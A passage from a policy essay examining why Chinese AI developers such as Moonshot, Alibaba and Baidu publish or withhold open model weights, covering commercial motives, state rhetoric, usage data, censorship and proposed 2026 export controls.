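Moonshot kept its models closed in 2024, when its Kimi chatbot was one of the most popular in China. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 drew attention away from the company. The Wire China (2025) reports that Moonshot began releasing its models after DeepSeek's rise, and quotes the newsletter author Tony Peng as saying that Kimi K2 restored the company's momentum that summer. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, may have other reasons for favoring openness, but he adopted it after a competitor had shown that it worked.

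Yang has since developed a theory of why open models might win. He explained it before K3's launch, in a China Daily interview at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. BCCCI's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work* reprints the interview. If open and closed models become about equally capable, he said, customers will stop choosing by ability. The number of tokens the world's computers can produce with each model will matter instead, and that depends on energy, chips and what he calls "token factories". More companies can build these factories for an open model, because anyone may run it, and more developers and distributors will gather around it. Closed models would keep part of the market, but open ones could produce more tokens in total and so create more economic value.

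The theory depends on the models being equal. At AGI-Next, Yang himself had argued that intelligence cannot be traded like electricity, because tokens from different models are not worth the same. As long as closed models remain better, a company may prefer a few tokens from Claude to many from Kimi, as Yao's example of the engineer suggests.

Yang also does not explain how much of the value would reach Moonshot, since outside hosts collect payments from their own customers. Moonshot's licence for K2 required very large commercial users to display the model's name, which brings recognition but no money. Richard Bian heads product operations for Ling, a family of open models from the Chinese company Ant Group. He told ChinaTalk that the real business difficulty is gross margin, the share of income left after the direct cost of serving customers. Heavy use of a model helps its developer financially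 only if the developer receives some of that margin.

Moonshot's investors may see open weights differently from its founders, because they include Alibaba and Tencent, which both run large clouds. If a customer leaves Moonshot's API to run Kimi on Alibaba's servers, Moonshot loses the sale to one of its own investors.

### Kimi K3 and the shortage of chips

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that accepts up to a million tokens of input, on 17 July 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. It published the weights on 27 July. According to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, they take up 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters.

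A company in this position might want to give its model away. Suppose Moonshot has enough chips to answer 100 requests a second and customers send 300. If it keeps the weights private, it has to turn 200 away, and many of those customers will go to an American competitor. If it publishes them, other hosts can answer the 200 while Moonshot goes on selling the 100 it can handle. It gives up only income it could not have earned, and more companies build their products around Kimi. It can also use less of its scarce hardware to serve customers and more for research, which Lin said was difficult at Alibaba.

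The calculation looks worse once Moonshot has more chips. It will then want the other 200 requests back, but the hosts already have those customers and can keep them by charging less. They may also win over some of the original 100. K3's high price gives them more room to undercut Moonshot. O'Brien cites Bank of America analysts who found K3 the most expensive Chinese model yet, though still half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. City News Service puts the output price of DeepSeek's flagship at about a seventeenth of K3's. Liang argued that a developer can safely publish its model only if it keeps its margins moderate. Moonshot's costs are not public, so its margin on K3 may be modest despite the high price.

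Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". He expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer the model. American export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022, so the hosts best able to help are probably abroad, where they can buy hardware that Moonshot cannot. Chan thinks the controls make publishing models more attractive to Chinese companies but do not fully explain why they do it. City News Service also calls sharing the work of hosting the model a "pragmatic hardware calculation", but does not attribute the idea to anyone at Moonshot. Moonshot did not respond to Krywko's request for comment.

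Moonshot's leaders have made statements that are consistent with Chan's explanation but don't quite give it. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", but Fortune (2026) uses the quote to explain why Chinese developers had to make their models more efficient, not why they publish them. WAM's *China's Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026) reports that Yang wants to win users by being more open than American systems and more widely available. Availability is closest to Chan's point, since a company that has closed its own subscriptions can make its model more available only if it runs on other people's machines. Yang's most ambitious reason is that open models are the most effective way to speed up the development of AGI, as he told the Chinese site GeekPark in an interview summarised in Arab48's *مطور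 "كيمي K3": "أوبن إيه آي" لم تبتكر جديدًا* (2026).

The order of events also suggests that the shortage did not cause the release. Moonshot had published the weights of every major model since K2 in July 2025, and it launched K3 under the title *Open Frontier Intelligence* before it ran out of capacity. It had already promised the release, and the shortage gave it another reason to follow through.

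Moonshot released more than it had promised. Along with the weights and a technical report, it published three pieces of its own infrastructure, called MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists fast code for the model's attention calculations, software that passes data between the parts of the model, and tools for running many agents at once. These make K3 cheaper or easier for other companies to use. A developer that saw outside hosts mainly as competitors would probably have kept such tools to itself, so their release is some of the best evidence that Moonshot wants others to run its model.

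Yang's theory depends on open models matching closed ones, which K3 has not yet done. It came first in Arena's public ranking of how well models write the visible part of websites, and Arena's head said that Chinese open models were now surpassing closed American ones. But Moonshot concedes in its *Kimi K3* announcement that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and The Decoder reports that an independent British test found K3's cyber abilities far behind those of the leading models.

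## Openness as shared benefit and national standing

Chinese company leaders also defend open weights as a benefit to other people and to China's national standing. They argue that people who could never train a large model, or pay an American company for heavy use of one, can use an open Chinese model. They also argue that by giving its models away, China shows that it contributes to world technology instead of only borrowing from it. Speakers often combine these arguments, but only the second depends on the model being Chinese. An equally good open model from an American company would give a hospital in Kenya the same access without raising China's standing.

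### Access for those who cannot build or pay

Kai-Fu Lee makes the access argument in the most detail. He once ran Google China and now heads the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures and 01.AI, a Beijing company that sells AI systems to businesses. In *Open vs. closed AI models*, an interview with the consulting firm Capgemini, he says that training a leading model from scratch is unrealistic for most countries, and that renting an American one gives them little control over their data or the model's behaviour. He recommends taking a good open model and training it further on local language, values and law. He estimates that this costs a few million dollars, compared with a few hundred million for a new model.

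Lee also says Chinese models can cost a sixth to a tenth as much as American ones, so he expects companies and countries that "cannot afford closed platforms at scale" to choose them. He predicts a split like the one between iPhone and Android, with closed models earning most of the profit and open ones reaching many more people.

In a Bloomberg interview that the blogger mvark (2025) transcribed in *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*, Lee says that 01.AI now builds on whichever open model is best and never has to pay DeepSeek or Alibaba for it. His argument explains why users want open weights, but not why a developer should supply them. On that question, he told Capgemini that Chinese companies share because they cannot win with closed models, and he compared them to a study group whose members know that none of them will win a Nobel Prize alone.

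Yan Junjie, the founder of the AI supplier MiniMax, gave a speech called "Everyone's AI" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. In the English text that MiniMax (2025) published, he said that AGI "must serve the many, not the few" and gave three reasons to expect that no company would monopolise AI: companies train their models for different purposes, applications increasingly combine several specialised models, and open models are catching up with closed ones. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has likewise argued that open models spread power more widely.

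Open weights are a fairly small part of Yan's speech. His hope for wide access depends more on falling costs. He said that running a leading model had become about ten times cheaper in a year and might become ten times cheaper again within another year or two, but closed models can get cheaper too. MiniMax later announced on Hugging Face that Yan, its chief executive, would give 1 per cent of the company's equity, out of his own shares, to support open-source developers over four years. That promise is better evidence that he cares about openness in particular, because it would cost him something.

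### From borrower to contributor

Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that China should contribute to world technology instead of freeriding on it. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot made a similar case in spring 2026 in *Positioning Chinese large models as a foundation for global innovation*, an article for the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily. He wrote that people used to associate China's internet industry with its huge number of users, but that the country now has models that can compete with the world's best. He added that Chinese open models led global downloads in 2025 and that foreign institutions now study them. He wrote that Moonshot wanted to "provide accessible AI technologies to the world" and add "Chinese insights and strength" to innovation.

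Yang's best example is Moonshot's redesign of the residual connection, the part of a transformer that adds a layer's input to its output. He called it the first such redesign in ten years. An idea like this is more of a contribution than a widely downloaded model, because researchers anywhere can build it into their own models. But Moonshot explained the redesign in a technical report, which it could have published without releasing its weights.

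Lee sees a different national benefit. In a talk summarised in 21CTO's *Why Open-Source Is the Key to China's AI Future*, he said people would eventually credit DeepSeek with keeping China from falling behind the United States, less for its technical ability than for leading other Chinese companies to publish their models. On this view, China benefits because its companies learn from one another, whether or not foreigners admire their openness.

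### The state's version

President Xi Jinping combined the two arguments when he opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called on countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He asked them to help the Global South, a loose term for the world's poorer countries, build its AI abilities so that unequal access would not create a "new historical injustice". He also described China as a responsible major country that provides the world with AI-related public goods.

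Xi's specific promises had little to do with open weights, and he did not promise anyone a model or the computers to run one. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes, set up cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, and help 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, cautions against treating the speech as a blanket endorsement of open weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) traces Xi's wording to China's 2017 national AI plan, which predates large language models and used the phrase to mean sharing technology in general. He also points out that Xi paired openness with a demand for security and human control, which Chinese officials may one day use to justify restrictions.

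Other officials have mentioned models more directly. Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, promised at a meeting during the conference that China would provide powerful open-source models to the world, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang had already told China's legislature in March that the country's models led the global open-source ecosystem, and that he promised support for open-source communities.

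The legislature approved the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, at the same annual session. The government commits to "strengthen the open-source ecosystem", in the English translation hosted by WKO, the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber. This line ends a passage about chips, industrial software and smart factories, so it probably refers to ordinary software as well as AI. A separate list of plans for global cooperation includes faster development of open-source technology and communities around the world. Neither passage mentions model weights.

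State media have used the term much more broadly. *'Open-source' nature of Chinese modernization and its global significance* (2026), a People's Daily commentary from the same month, applies "open source" to China's whole path of development. It argues that China learned from other countries and adapted the lessons to its own conditions, and that other countries can now do the same with China's experience. It also argues that some Western countries kicked away the ladder once they had climbed it, whereas China is willing to "offer a ladder". The commentary does not discuss AI models, but its use of a software term to praise a country suggests how much prestige the term had gained in Beijing.

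The day before Xi's speech, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster used the term more combatively. The Business Times' *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (2026) reports that the account, Yuyuan Tantian, called for an open-source AI ecosystem built by all countries, while state media were accusing the United States of putting up an "AI Iron Curtain".

### Echoes and motives

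Company leaders supported open weights before the state did, but they were not the first to use the general language of sharing. Alibaba began publishing Qwen in August 2023 and Liang made his case for openness in July 2024, well before Premier Li's report or Xi's speech. Yan spoke of AI for the many a year before Xi did. But at the conference where Yan spoke, the Chinese government released a plan describing AI as an international public good, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The official phrase about openness dates from 2017, before Liang, Yan or Yang founded their AI companies.

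Yang's article looks most like an echo of official statements. It appeared after Premier Li had praised open models. People's Daily reporter Gu Yekai compiled and edited it from an interview, so some of its official-sounding phrases may not be Yang's own. Gu again attributed almost the same remark about foreign researchers to Yang in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, November 2026).

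These founders also have reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Premier Li has invited first Liang and then Yan to his meetings with business leaders and experts (Geopolitechs, *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier*), and later Yang (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI*). Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the day Xi spoke. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* called the release "seemingly coordinated", but Moonshot could have picked the date because the world's technology reporters were in Shanghai.

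These speeches don't show which motive matters most, since founders could have given them whether they wanted to help poor countries, win official favour or attract foreign customers. Commercial pressure probably came first for some companies. Lee practically admits this, and Moonshot opened its models only after DeepSeek's success. The founders may still be sincere, since people often come to believe in a policy they adopted out of necessity.

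### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese open models are now the most widely downloaded in the world. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 leading open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. In spring 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from its site over the past year, the largest share of any country. Much of the lead comes from Qwen. By mid-August, Hugging Face had counted about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). CCPIT is a Chinese trade promotion body, but Fortune (2026) gives the same numbers for Google and Meta.

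Other download figures are harder to interpret. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen. Fortune describes this as a six-month total, while CCPIT describes it as a running total from all websites, including China's own ModelScope. In April 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, put Qwen alone at more than half of the world's open-model downloads, but did not say which models the total includes. It cannot be the same total that Hugging Face used to calculate a 41 per cent share for all Chinese models, and it probably leaves out the huge number of models that individuals upload.

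Downloads are also a poor count of users, because one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of the site's all-time downloads, and no model from 2026 had reached the top 25. If that summary is accurate, downloads mostly measure the use of small and older models. Wide use of small models is good for access, since they run on cheap machines, but download totals are weak evidence of demand for the models that are supposed to prove China's technical strength.

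Token counts measure use more directly. OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to models from many companies. People's Daily reports that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens there in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, and had ranked first for 29 weeks in a row. The newspaper does not give OpenRouter's total, so readers cannot calculate the Chinese share, and it does not separate open models from closed ones. The reported figure is about 17 trillion tokens a day, while the same article puts daily use within China at more than 500 trillion. OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers who compare models and prices. The count excludes large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Chinese models are probably less dominant elsewhere.

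Thorbecke reports a rough estimate by a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that, among companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI, about 80 per cent use Chinese models. If 25 of every 100 start-ups that pitch to the firm use open models, then about 20 of the 100 use a Chinese one. *The Global South's new AI architects* (2026), an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, misquotes the estimate. It says that 80 per cent of the open-source AI start-ups that leading venture capital firms have already invested in use Chinese models, but the partner was describing companies still seeking investment.

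Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 is better documented. Cursor disclosed it in March 2026, a few months after investors had valued the company at $29.3 billion, so it could certainly have paid for an American model. Its choice of Kimi is strong evidence of the model's quality, but not of access for the poor. The case also exposes a weakness in the argument about national standing. Thorbecke notes that Cursor's statement confirmed long-running speculation, so a Chinese model had been helping to run a popular American product for some time without its makers getting public credit.

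Governments are using Chinese models too. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built a model for Southeast Asian languages called Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 on Alibaba's Qwen and released it in late 2025. Leslie Teo, who leads its AI products, called the work with Alibaba a milestone for making AI more representative of the region. This is very close to what Lee recommends, but Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world and has its own AI engineers. Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese state website, reports that Malaysia announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek, though an announcement is weaker evidence than a released model. Good figures on use in much poorer countries are scarce, so the evidence that Chinese models are popular is much stronger than the evidence that they have reached the people Xi was talking about.

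### Hardware and dependence

A free model is of little use to people who cannot run it. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, which a small firm in Lagos and most universities cannot afford. In his 2025 speech, Yan said that models had hardly grown for a year and a half because people avoid slow ones. But a year later Moonshot launched K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

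Supporters of openness can answer that most users do not need to own such hardware, because they can pay one of several competing hosts to run K3 or use a smaller model that is good enough for many jobs.

Both replies are sound, but neither option provides all the benefits claimed in the access argument. The Mail & Guardian article describes a hypothetical university in Brazil that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, safe from any change in another country's export laws. If the university uses K3 through a foreign host, it loses that protection, although it can still switch hosts. If it runs a small Qwen model itself, it has full control but a weaker model. Only users with a lot of money can have both the best open model and full control of it.

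Dependence can also come from the technology and contracts around a model. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026) describes how a country that adopts one layer of Chinese technology has reason to adopt the next, because the parts work well together and replacing them becomes expensive. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's collection that the popularity of Chinese open models gives China a rare chance to make the world dependent on its technology. The model itself probably creates the least dependence, since a user can keep it forever or replace it with another, whereas data centres and long contracts are harder to leave.

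### Missing data and political censorship

Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, told the German broadcaster DW that Chinese models are quite open in weight but slightly less open in source (Zheng, 2026, *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*). The lack of published training data and full training code matters little to a company that only wants to use or adapt a model, as Singapore's experience shows, but it matters more to a country that wants to learn how to make one. That country can improve the model it has, but it must wait for Alibaba or Moonshot to release a better base model.

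Political censorship is another problem. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, points out that Chinese models must follow official limits on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown and Taiwan. Webster notes that developers build some of these limits into the weights themselves, so they reach everyone who downloads the model.

Lee's frozen pizza comparison offers a partial answer. He says that a model tends to reflect the values of the country where its developer trained it, and that people elsewhere can train it further to suit their own. His examples are Islamic countries with their own rules on alcohol and marriage; he did not mention Chinese censorship in the interview. Further training should also work against censorship, at least for obvious refusals. A user who finds that a model will not discuss Tiananmen can fine-tune it on accurate answers. Slanted or incomplete answers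 are harder to correct because someone has to notice them first, and a small firm using the model to summarise the news may never check.

Taiwan has chosen to rely less on Chinese models. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, writes that it is developing its own language model from local government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters. She doubts that Beijing would support the project, despite Xi's call in Shanghai for AI that respects the cultures of different countries.

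## Chinese arguments for keeping models closed

In April 2024, eight months after Alibaba began giving away its Qwen models, Baidu's founder and chief executive, Robin Li (Li Yanhong in Chinese), told his staff that open models made little sense. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and sells access to its ERNIE models. Li became the country's most prominent defender of closed models, although he later published some of Baidu's own. Alibaba and Zhipu made the opposite change in spring 2026, keeping new models private after a year of celebrated open releases.

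### Robin Li's case in 2024

Li's main reason was commercial. TechNode's *Open-source models make little sense, says Baidu CEO* (2024) quotes him as saying that "being closed source allows us to make money", and that only a company that makes money can attract computing power and talent. Three months later, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said that openness helps attract talent.

Li also thought closed models were better value. He said a closed model must be cheaper to run and quicker to respond than an equally capable open one, and more capable than an open one of the same size. Pandaily's *The Closed-Source Model Will Continue to Lead in Capabilities* reports his reasoning that the strongest models in both China and the United States were closed, and that developers make the best small models by distilling large ones. In his view, a company with a powerful private model can therefore produce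 a better cheap model than a company that starts with a small one.

*Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reports Li's complaint that open models were often small and that nobody had verified them on a large scale. This was a reasonable description of the market at the time, but it doesn't show that secrecy makes a model better, since a weights file costs the same to run before and after its developer publishes it. Li's argument holds only while the companies with the best models choose to keep them private, and DeepSeek published R1 nine months later.

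Li Yanhong's argument about feedback is stronger. Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed* reports him saying that open models are not a case of everyone gathering firewood, an allusion to a Chinese saying that a fire burns higher when many people bring wood. Open-source software does work that way. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can correct the faulty line and send the correction to the maintainers, who add it to everyone's version. A model has no faulty line to correct, because what it has learned is spread across billions of numbers, and Li said it was hard to understand why they have the values they do. A user can fine-tune a private copy, but the developer has no simple way to combine thousands of altered copies into a better original.

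Alibaba's experience with Qwen only partly contradicts him, since users reported faults but Lin Junyang's team still had to repair them itself.

Other Chinese executives publicly disagreed with Li. Zhou Hongyi, who heads the cybersecurity company 360, called the claim that open models are inferior "nonsense" at a Harvard forum that April. Caixin Global's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024) reports that many people took this as a reply to Li.

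Li maintained his position in 2024. At the World AI Conference that July, he said open models were useful for research and teaching, according to Sina Technology (2024). Zhang (2025) recalls that he also called them an "intellectual tax", Chinese slang for money people waste because they don't know better. In another internal speech that September, he said that open models had no advantage in efficiency or cost and that the gap between models would widen, according to Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024).

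The efficiency claim makes most sense as a comparison between a shared service and a private copy. If a firm rents a server to run an open model and uses it for two hours a day, it pays for 22 idle hours. Baidu can keep the same server busy with requests from many customers. But a hosting company can do this with an open model too, so the argument favours buying from a host over running one's own copy, whether or not the weights are closed.

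Li's advice also suited Baidu, which had a model to sell. He told AI start-ups that their main strength should not be a model of their own, which would take too much money and time, and he promised that Baidu would never take application developers' livelihoods. That may have been good advice for most of them, but those that followed it would need to use somebody else's model.

### Baidu opens ERNIE 4.5

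Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 on 30 June 2025. Li had explained the decision on an earnings call in February, a few weeks after DeepSeek's R1 appeared. He said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models helps adoption, because people are curious to try them. Baidu was still competing with DeepSeek on price, and Zhang reports that in April it offered its X1 Turbo model at a quarter of the price of R1.

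Li's new reason is compatible with most of his 2024 argument. A model can spread faster when it is free, even if nobody sends back improvements and a closed one would earn more. Baidu's later conduct suggests that he had not abandoned the commercial argument. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* points out that Baidu kept its next flagship, ERNIE 5.0, closed while older generations stayed open.

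The strongest models remained closed, as Li predicted. But by 2026 open models trailed the best closed ones by a few months and businesses were building products on them, so he was wrong to treat them as suitable only for the classroom.

### The closed releases of spring 2026

In spring 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services on its own cloud, and Zhipu did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk grouped these with two leading video models that were also closed, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0.

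ByteDance had not changed its approach. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that ByteDance publishes some models but holds back its flagship image and video generators. Thorbecke's claim that the company has always kept its models closed is slightly too strong.

Alibaba's turn to closed models was also less sudden than it looked. Its top Qwen models had been closed since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Alibaba was selling the models customers would pay most for while still giving away smaller ones, which spread its name. For example, CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview with stronger instruction-following capabilities* (2026) reports that Alibaba released the weights of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model three days before it previewed the larger, closed Qwen3.6-Max.

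The companies appear to have said little in public about why they closed these models. For Alibaba, the best evidence is a reported internal dispute. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese press accounts from January 2026 that the technical team wanted to release all weights, while management cared more about API revenue. It adds that the split may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, who had defended openness on state television that same month. Moonshot had a similar disagreement. The Strategist article cites conversations in May with Moonshot technicians, who said that the research team favoured openness, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models.

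Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had already argued for developing both open and closed models in a People's Daily article in May 2025. He called them the industry's "two legs", which together would develop the ecosystem and safeguard national security. He was explaining how AI companies should apply Xi Jinping's political thought, so the security language may partly reflect that purpose. His general argument also doesn't explain why Zhipu closed GLM-5-Turbo.

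ChinaTalk's explanation was that Chinese developers needed money. It put Western venture capital at six times the size of China's and said all of it was going to American laboratories. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese state had spent heavily on chips but had barely begun to fund model developers. Cheung and Wang similarly report that the four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts invested less than $40 billion.

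Thorbecke argues that Chinese companies could escape a domestic price war by closing their best models, and that Zhipu and MiniMax also had to satisfy shareholders after going public.

Alibaba chose to keep models closed even though it is far richer than Moonshot, which went on publishing its best models, so scarce funding cannot be the whole explanation. Webster interprets Alibaba's decision as a commercial choice that follows from its cloud business. Moonshot, which was short of chips, had less to gain from keeping its weights private.

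### Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max

On 19 July 2026 Alibaba said its next series, Qwen3.8, would be open. The Strategist attributes this to Xi's call for openness two days earlier. But Moonshot had also just launched Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights, which would have put pressure on Alibaba regardless of what Xi said.

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them at a time. Quartz (2026) reports that Alibaba had never released the weights of a model this large. A Reuters article in Business Standard listed Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 among the leading Chinese open-weight models.

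That description is correct, but the licence is fairly restrictive. Alibaba published the small Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, but wrote its own terms for the large model. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that a company selling access to the large model, or an AI work assistant built on it, needs a separate licence once its total revenue passes $50 million in any 12 months. A bank with billions in revenue can run the model for its own staff without a separate licence, but a large hosting company must negotiate one. Webster says Alibaba was following Moonshot in seeking a share of the hosts' revenue.

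Such a licence partly addresses Li's objection that open models have no business model. The developer gives up control of the weights but can still charge the companies most likely to take its customers, provided those companies respect the licence.

Alibaba nevertheless kept the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, private when it launched the model on 16 November. It promised to publish smaller versions soon, as it had done with earlier flagships. Qwen4-Max launched at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), compared with $2 and $6 for the open model it replaced (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*). These prices give no evidence that Alibaba closed the model to charge more, but it no longer has to share the income with other hosts.

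### The state's case for control

The government also played a part in these decisions. China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster traces the idea to a 2014 statement by Xi that each depends on the other. Webster thinks the government has not yet settled how to balance the two.

Webster also explains why officials had not yet stopped any major release. He doubts they fear dissidents with downloaded models, because China already monitors its internet closely. A cyberattacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model, and China was already vulnerable to the most capable foreign governments. American laboratories are about six months ahead, so they will probably encounter any new danger first, which gives Beijing time to react. He thinks a serious cyber incident, or proof that a model can help make a biological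 weapon, is more likely to change policy.

The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese national standards committee issued in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open model pass to whatever people build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train harmful ones. The framework is guidance and does not ban open releases.

Legal scholars have proposed firmer rules. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property tribunal of the Supreme People's Court, Gu Lingyun of Peking University warned that neither developers nor regulators can trace published weights once people have altered them and passed them on. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers only have to register the release of basic models, that frontier models undergo a security assessment and export controls, and that models bearing on national security in principle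 not be published. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Cheung and Wang, who describe these proposals, note that by late July a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public.

Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. The options included barring the models' public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

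### The October 2026 proposal

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

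- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use, safety or training efficiency.

No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have reached the training threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen3.8-Max all exceed 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test could cover many smaller models, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

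Under the proposal, whether a company needs an export licence depends on how it shares a model abroad. If Alibaba trained a new model with 3 trillion parameters, it would need a licence to give the weights to a foreign hosting company, but not to let a German company use the model through an API. Publishing the weights would also count as an export, but The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government promised streamlined procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licences. The proposal doesn't cover weights that are already public.

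The proposal was still a draft on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Only the requirement to register exports of the listed technologies in advance was already in force, and it had not stopped open releases. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so.

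The Commerce Ministry gave misuse as a reason for the controls. Its spokesperson mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and said that AI must remain under human control. The draft's ban on exporting some tools that write malicious code fits that explanation. The tests for frontier models fit it less well, since efficient training or a large number of users does not make a model more dangerous. Those tests make more sense as a way to protect valuable technology. ChinaTalk likewise classes the frontier-model controls as mainly a protection of intellectual property, although Xi treats protecting intellectual property as part of national security.

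Qwen4-Max is large enough to need a licence under the draft, and Alibaba launched it the day after the public comment period ended. The proposal may have influenced Alibaba's decision to keep the weights private. But the company had kept the weights of similar models private before the government proposed anything. The draft also did not force every developer to withhold weights, since Moonshot released a model's weights in November.

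### Misuse as a reason to withhold weights

No Chinese company leader appears to have cited the risk of catastrophic misuse as the reason for withholding a model's weights. Scholars and officials in China make that argument, but company leaders who discuss misuse have mostly talked about making models safer to release.

Alibaba comes closest to making a safety argument for closed weights with Qwen4-Max. It said it had removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks, kept data useful for defence, and added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But neither Stan nor Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* quotes Alibaba as saying it kept the weights private for safety. The company also had a commercial reason to keep them private.

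Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, made the clearest statement about the danger at an event in Hong Kong in November, when he said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". Tencent had reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August.

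These steps show that Chinese developers take misuse more seriously than Liang's silence on the subject might suggest. But most came after the government had begun to discuss controls, so it is hard to tell how much developers were worried about attacks and how much about regulators. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, says that removing attack material from training data balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method can eliminate the risk.

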